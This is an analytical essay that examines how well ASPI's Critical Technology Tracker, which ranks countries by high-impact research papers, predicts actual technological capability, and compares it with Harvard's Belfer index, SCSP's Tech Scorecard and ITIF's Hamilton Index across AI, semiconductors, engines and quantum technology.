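Published papers leave out research that governments and companies keep secret. Wong Leung and colleagues suggest that some American work on engines, directed-energy weapons and underwater vehicles moved into classified or company laboratories after American publications peaked. If so, the tracker would record a decline where there was none. They add that China probably does the same. But a drop in publications can mean either that a country has stopped working on a technology or that it has made enough progress to hide its work, and the tracker can't distinguish the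 two.

A company's rank is also a poor guide to what it can make. The Aero Engine Corporation of China is the highest-ranked Chinese company in aircraft engine research, but it is 22nd overall, behind many universities that build no commercial engines. Huawei, one of the world's largest suppliers of mobile network equipment, is the highest-ranked Chinese company in advanced radiofrequency communication, but it is 58th overall. A company that protects its results with patents or secrecy has less reason to publish them, so the ranking is probably least informative about the organizations closest to production.

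### Artificial intelligence

AI is a good current test because people can compare the products directly. In the 2024 edition, China had 36.5 percent of high-impact papers in machine learning, compared with 15.4 percent for the runner-up. The December 2025 update in The Strategist gave China a high monopoly-risk rating in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. By the March 2026 update, China also led in natural language processing, the field that includes large language models.

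The strongest public AI models are still American. China makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the American ones. Tolomia (2026), in a Quartz article on Bloomberg Intelligence's technology forecasts, reports an estimate that the top Chinese systems were about 3 percent behind in October.

Patents don't account for the American lead either, since *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, also puts China ahead. However, the underlying study, *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), finds that Chinese AI inventors rely more on advanced American research than Americans do on Chinese research. Access to chips matters too. Rafael Reif, former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has pointed out that China has not managed to make leading-edge chips for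 the most advanced models, according to Hvylya's *Global science rankings reveal a tectonic shift toward one country*. Leading AI companies also now publish little about how they train their best models. Google ranked first in natural language processing research in the 2024 edition, but some of the most valuable American work since then has probably never appeared in a journal.

None of this refutes ASPI, which claims that a lead in research indicates future technological capability. Bloomberg Intelligence expects China to lead in large language models by 2030. If it does, AI will be one of the fields where the tracker's ranking was a better predictor.

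### ASPI's defense

ASPI's reports concede much of what the critics say. Gaida and colleagues wrote in the first edition that turning research into major technological gains is difficult and requires other inputs. Wong Leung and colleagues called research "only one piece of the puzzle" and wrote that China is sometimes ahead in research because "it's actually behind in the development and commercialisation of that technology". On this view, the engine papers show China trying to solve a problem that other countries solved earlier. Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University, told You that the tracker is a good measure of academic momentum but can't show a country's overall capacity to innovate.

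ASPI says the data provide insight into "strategy, intent and potential future capabilities". Its main example is China's August 2021 test of a nuclear-capable hypersonic missile, which reportedly surprised American intelligence. Gaida and colleagues argue that a tool like the tracker would have made the test less surprising, because China wrote 48.49 percent of high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines, including hypersonic ones. That percentage covers 2018 to 2022, so it includes papers published after the test. The later 21-year data support the argument better, because they show China passing the United States in annual output on aircraft engines in 2011. An analyst could have seen China's interest well before 2021, but not whether a missile would work.

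ASPI responds to the Taiwanese case by pointing to Taiwan's earlier chip research, which ranked third in 2003–2007 and second from 2008 to 2010. Wong Leung and colleagues see Taiwan's current chip industry as partly the result of that work. They also counted active patent families, which are groups of applications for the same invention with at least one valid or under review. Taiwan still had the third-largest total in chips, behind China and the United States, even though its share of new papers and new patent applications had been falling since 2017.

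The history explains how Taiwan became able to make advanced chips, but not why it surpassed other countries in making them. The United States led chip research throughout the 2000s, and in 2003 it published seven times as many high-impact papers as the Netherlands, which ranked second. Someone using the tracker then to predict which country would manufacture the most advanced chips would have picked the United States.

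ASPI's patent data on aircraft engines support its case better. China passed the United States in high-impact papers in 2011, but the United States filed the most active patent families each year until 2019. By 2022 China led in both annual filings and the accumulated total. Its lead in papers came about eight years before its lead in patents, as expected if papers are a leading indicator. However, the patent count includes unapproved applications, and China's engines have yet to catch up.

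ASPI also has practical reasons for preferring papers. Patent ownership and venture capital figures have the problems described earlier, and Gaida and colleagues note that detailed, consistent data on research funding around the world would be ideal for tracking research effort but don't exist. Papers also appear early in a technology's life, when governments still have time to respond. Wong Leung and colleagues consider it "a very short-term attitude" to dismiss China's research because other countries are ahead in manufacturing. These are good reasons to track papers, but they don't establish how well papers predict capability.

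### What would count against the indicator

If a research lead can mean either that a country is ahead or that it is catching up, the ranking is consistent with both good and bad Chinese engines. To make a prediction that could fail, ASPI would have to say how long research takes to become capability and what would count as success. It could predict, for instance, that Chinese airliner engines will match the reliability of American ones by 2031, 20 years after China took the lead in papers. ASPI has projected publication counts to 2030 but has set no such deadline for the technologies themselves.

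The tracker's historical data would also allow an immediate test. If a research lead predicts capability 15 or 20 years later, American industry should now be ahead in most of the 60 technologies in which the United States led in papers from 2003 to 2007. It is ahead in aircraft engines but well behind in batteries and commercial drones. In 2003, the United States produced 30 percent of high-impact papers on batteries, compared with China's 10 percent, and more than 80 percent of those on drones and collaborative robots.

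ASPI could reply that the trend matters more than the rank, and that China's share was already growing in those years. If that is right, the tracker's headline number, the count of technologies in which each country ranks first, is the wrong one to watch. Wong Leung and colleagues also describe a "remarkable correlation" between countries' solar research and their solar manufacturing over two decades. But in China the two rose together, so the rise in research did not come early enough to predict the rise in manufacturing.

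The claim about strategy and intent is better supported. A sustained rise in engine papers from military universities is good evidence that a government wants better engines, even if it never gets them.

### Whether headlines keep to the caveats

Some news coverage treats a lead in research as a lead in technology. Asia Times opened its story on the December 2025 update by reporting that China led the world in nearly 90 percent of critical technologies, with nuclear energy among its examples. SCMP's headline, *China leads US in global competition for key emerging technologies, study finds*, omits the word "research", although the summary beneath it includes it. The headline of You's article in *Nature* does say that China leads "research", as does Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. The Information Age article also quotes ASPI's warning that China is sometimes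 ahead in papers because it is behind in products.

ASPI's own wording has encouraged readers to treat a research lead as a lead in working technology. The 2023 report opened by claiming that Western democracies were "losing the global technological competition". The headline of a March 2026 article in The Strategist described China as "moving towards monopoly" in ever more technologies. The article explained that the tracker does not measure a country's current level in any technology, and it described 41 technologies as being at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, but it later called China's lead in those 41 "now monopolistic". The risk rating is based on counts of papers and institutions, so it does not show whether China has built any of the technologies.

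## How other technology indices rank the same countries

Other rankings of the same technologies often put the United States first. In July 2025, MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race* cited two studies with opposite findings on whether China was already ahead. A new Harvard index ranked the United States first in all five of its fields, while ASPI had found China decisively ahead in crucial areas. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Harvard combines papers with investment, computers, factories and laws, while ASPI counts only papers.

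### Harvard's index

The Belfer Center, a research center at the Harvard Kennedy School, published its index in June 2025. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, scored 25 countries in five sectors. Theirs is a composite index, meaning a ranking that combines several measures using chosen weights. Each sector has eight to ten components, such as funding or regulation. On every measure the country with the highest figure gets 1, the country with the lowest gets 0, and the others fall in between:

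score = (the country's figure − the lowest figure) ÷ (the highest figure − the lowest figure)

The team multiplies each component's score by its weight and adds up the results to get a sector score, then combines the five sectors in the same way.

| Sector | Weight in the index | Heaviest components within the sector | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 35% | Chip design and tools 32.5%; funding and revenue 20%; human capital 20% | US ahead |
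| AI | 25% | Funding 20%; human capital 20%; algorithms, computing power and data 15% each | US well ahead |
| Biotechnology | 20% | Human capital 25%; drug production 20%; genetic engineering and vaccine research 15% each | US narrowly ahead |
| Space | 15% | Security, funding and human capital 15% each | US well ahead |
| Quantum | 5% | Funding 20%; human capital, computing, communications and sensing 15% each | US ahead overall, China in sensing and communications |

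Rosenbach and colleagues put Europe's combined total at roughly half of America's and two-thirds of China's, so China's total must be about three-quarters of America's. The data, mostly from 2023, include AI investment figures from the OECD, chip market shares from the Boston Consulting Group and an American industry association, and patent counts from the World Intellectual Property Organization.

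Harvard's index uses the ASPI tracker's paper counts in at least one component of every sector, usually to measure human capital. The components that rely at least partly on these counts together account for 27.5 percent of the index's weight. The counts are the only measure of quantum sensing, so Harvard's finding that China has a substantial edge there repeats ASPI's result and can't confirm it. In the space sector, the human capital measure depends partly on papers about launch systems, a very small field in the tracker.

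Papers are also a doubtful measure of human capital. Rosenbach and colleagues conclude from them that China dominates in AI talent, while ASPI's own Talent Tracker, which counts authors, puts the United States first. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that publications are "an imperfect proxy" and that important AI work increasingly happens in companies. They measure computing power by the number of supercomputers on the TOP500, a public list that misses much of the capacity companies use for AI. They measure data by internet users and broadband subscriptions, which helps explain why China, with its huge population, leads in that component.

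The weights produce some odd results. Chip manufacturing makes up 10 percent of the semiconductor score, and so 3.5 percent of the whole index. Taiwan ranks seventh overall, behind Britain and Germany, although Rosenbach and colleagues themselves say its leading company, TSMC, accounts for 70 to 90 percent of the most advanced chip production.

Composite indices from Harvard, Stanford University and Tortoise Media all rank the United States first and China second in AI, according to *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025), a companion report on France from Harvard's Belfer Center. The results aren't fully independent, since Harvard takes its count of notable AI models from Stanford.

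### The Tech Scorecard

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which helped pay for the first edition of ASPI's tracker, now publishes a comparison of its own. Its Tech Scorecard covers only the United States and China and examines one technology at a time, in five categories:

- Innovation leadership covers research, system performance and technical standards.
- Industrial capacity covers factories, materials and other inputs.
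- Market ecosystem covers investment and commercial success.
- Talent pipeline covers training, attracting and keeping skilled people.
- National leverage covers government strategy, regulation and alliances.

Analysts choose different metrics for each technology and rate each metric's importance as high, medium or low. They then score both countries from 1 to 5 on every metric and calculate a weighted score for each category. SCSP gives no total score, because that would require assumptions about how much each category matters. Its experts instead judge who is ahead from the number of categories each country leads and the size of the gaps, which means they weight the categories without stating the weights.

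SCSP published five scorecards between March and October 2026. According to SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026), China is winning in robotics, while the United States has a slight overall lead in quantum technology and a narrowing one in biotechnology. For small modular nuclear reactors, SCSP's *Publications* page lists the United States as ahead in innovation and China in the other four categories. The autonomous vehicles scorecard shows the same pattern.

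In the tracker, by contrast, China leads research on nuclear energy as a whole. The two results are compatible, partly because SCSP's innovation category covers a system's performance as well as research on it, and partly because small reactors are only one branch of nuclear technology. The indices also differ on synthetic biology. You lists it among the technologies in which ASPI ranks China first, but SCSP's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) put the United States ahead, citing the country's companies and international partnerships as well as its basic research.

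SCSP acknowledges that expert judgment makes its scores subjective. It tries to limit this by consulting several experts and giving them written scoring rules. It also has an interest in how people receive the scorecard, because it presents it as a model for the work of a White House technology council it wants the government to create.

### Output and the effect of weights

The Hamilton Index measures the value of what each country produces in ten advanced industries. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a Washington think tank that wants the United States to compete harder with China in such industries. ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) uses OECD data that end in 2022. China led in seven of the ten industries that year and produced 24.9 percent of their combined output, compared with 22.3 percent for the United States.

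The index also ranks China first, but by a much smaller margin than the tracker does. The United States still leads in pharmaceuticals, in information technology and information services, and in "other transportation", which includes aircraft. That last result fits China's lag in building aircraft engines.

ITIF also reports a measure that adjusts for the size of each economy:

location quotient = (the country's share of world output in an industry) ÷ (its share of the world economy)

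The United States had 13.79 percent of the world's motor vehicle output and 25.39 percent of the world economy. Dividing the first share by the second gives a quotient of 0.54. Across all ten industries, Taiwan ranks first at 2.63, China is eighth, and the United States scores 0.88. As with the tracker's global share and top-10-percent rate, which country leads depends on whether the measure adjusts for size.

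ITIF's figures can also show how a ranking depends on its weights. The table below divides the ten industries into IT services and the other nine, with rounded shares calculated from ITIF's totals.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output in IT and information services | 36% | 9% |
| Share of world output in the other nine industries | 19% | 29% |
| Combined share if IT counts for 20% | 22% | 25% |
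| Combined share if IT counts for 30% | 24% | 23% |

China ranks first because IT makes up about 20 percent of output in the ten industries. If IT were given a weight above about 27 percent, the United States would rank first with the same output.

ITIF adds up dollars, so larger industries automatically count for more and it doesn't have to choose these weights. Harvard can't add supercomputers to patents and laws in the same way, so it has to decide how much each counts. It set its sector weights by rating each technology from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including military use and contribution to the economy. Semiconductors received 5 on all six, while AI received 3 for its economic contribution and 2 for its maturity.

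Changing those sector weights could not put China first overall, because the United States leads in all five sectors. But changing the weights within a sector could put China ahead in that sector, most easily in biotechnology, where the two countries are close. Harvard's online dashboard lets users try this.

### AI, semiconductors and quantum technology side by side

Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Pulls Ahead in Quantum Communications Security* (2026) compares the United States and China in quantum technology on 11 benchmarks. It finds the United States ahead in near-term computing and China ahead in secure communications. ASPI also ranks quantum computing and quantum communications separately.

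| Field | Index | What it counts | Leader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | ASPI's tracker | High-impact papers on machine learning | China | March 2026 |
| AI | Harvard, by Rosenbach and colleagues | Eight weighted components | United States | June 2025 |
| AI | SCSP's Gaps Analysis | Assessment using an earlier method than the scorecard | United States | January 2025 |
| AI, indirectly | Hamilton Index, by ITIF | Output of IT and information services | United States | May 2026, data for 2022 |
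| Semiconductors | ASPI's tracker | High-impact papers on advanced chips | China, narrowly | August 2024 |
| Semiconductors | Harvard, by Rosenbach and colleagues | Nine weighted components | United States | June 2025 |
| Semiconductors, indirectly | Hamilton Index, by ITIF | Output of computers and electronics | China | May 2026, data for 2022 |
| Quantum | ASPI's tracker | High-impact papers | United States in computing, China in sensors | August 2024 |
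| Quantum | Harvard, by Rosenbach and colleagues | Eight weighted components | United States | June 2025 |
| Quantum | SCSP's Tech Scorecard | Expert scores in five categories | United States, slightly | June 2026 |

Much of the disagreement over AI comes from how the indices treat funding, which makes up a fifth of Harvard's AI score but is left out of the tracker. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, puts American private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Counting Chinese state funds would narrow the gap.

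In semiconductors, Harvard's index gives the most weight to chip design and software tools, where American companies are strongest. The Hamilton Index counts chips together with other computer and electronic products, so China's lead in that category is weak evidence of its strength in advanced chips. In quantum technology, the indices mostly agree when they rank computing separately from sensing and communications. Harvard's index puts the United States first overall because it combines those uses with funding and other components.

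Other ways of counting papers also favor China. NNCTA's *Global Competitiveness*, a chapter of an American report on how to assess critical technologies, found that China had the highest share of the world's "disruptive" papers and of papers that start new fields. Citation researchers usually call a paper disruptive if later work cites it without also citing the research it built on. The finding is relevant to the objection that ASPI's 10 percent cutoff captures mostly ordinary work, but NNCTA calls the results early and recommends further study of what the measures indicate. A country's share of disruptive papers, like ASPI's global share, grows with the number of papers it publishes.

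### What the tracker does better

ASPI's tracker applies one measure to 74 narrow technologies. Harvard's index combines vaccines, gene editing and genetically modified crops into a single biotechnology score, which doesn't show whether a country is strong in one and weak in another. The tracker ranks vaccines and genetic engineering separately, and also ranks the institutions doing the research. In December 2025, for example, The Strategist reported that Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands was first in quantum computing, a field that most comparisons treat as a contest between the United States and China.

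ASPI's data also cover two decades. According to ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, China's share of high-impact research on aircraft engines rose from almost nothing in 2005 to around 75 percent in 2025. Harvard's index has only one edition. SCSP assesses trends, but over periods of one to ten years, depending on the metric. The Hamilton Index goes back further than the tracker, to 1995, but its industries are much broader than the tracker's technologies, and its latest data are three years older.

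Harvard is more open about its method, however, because anyone can see and change its weights, while ASPI keeps its search terms secret. ASPI's overview of all technologies also relies on weights. By default it counts each technology equally, so space launch matters as much as machine learning, which has hundreds of times as many papers. ASPI has planned an option to count every paper equally instead.

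### ASPI and patents

ASPI plans to add patents and other intellectual property to the tracker, which would bring it closer to measuring working technology. It had already tried patents in a pilot study before the tracker existed. *Benchmarking critical technologies* (Liao, Hoffman and Winkler, November 2021) examined hydrogen energy, solar power, genetic engineering, and vaccines and medical countermeasures in China, Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The Australian government gave A$150,000 for the study.

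Liao and colleagues counted patents and measured their quality with a commercial index based on how heavily later patents depend on them and how much of the world market they protect. They judged research papers by the average citation rates of the journals that published them. They concluded that "it isn't possible to directly compare countries against each other", because governments want different things from a technology. They instead rated each country from 1 to 5 on its progress toward its own policy goals, whereas the tracker ASPI launched sixteen months later compares countries directly.

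China had filed the most patent applications, but their impact did not match their number. American patents were numerous and influential. Australia and India had far fewer patents, but the impact of those patents was closer to the American level. Liao and colleagues thought Chinese companies were mostly patenting specific applications of existing technology. The newer study by Lerner and colleagues gives a more favorable picture of China, though it covers different technologies.

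ASPI plans to add papers published in 2026 to the tracker in June 2027, but its published plans include no date for adding patents and no detail on whether it will simply count them or adjust for their quality. Based on the 2021 evidence, China would rank higher by a simple count and the United States by average impact.
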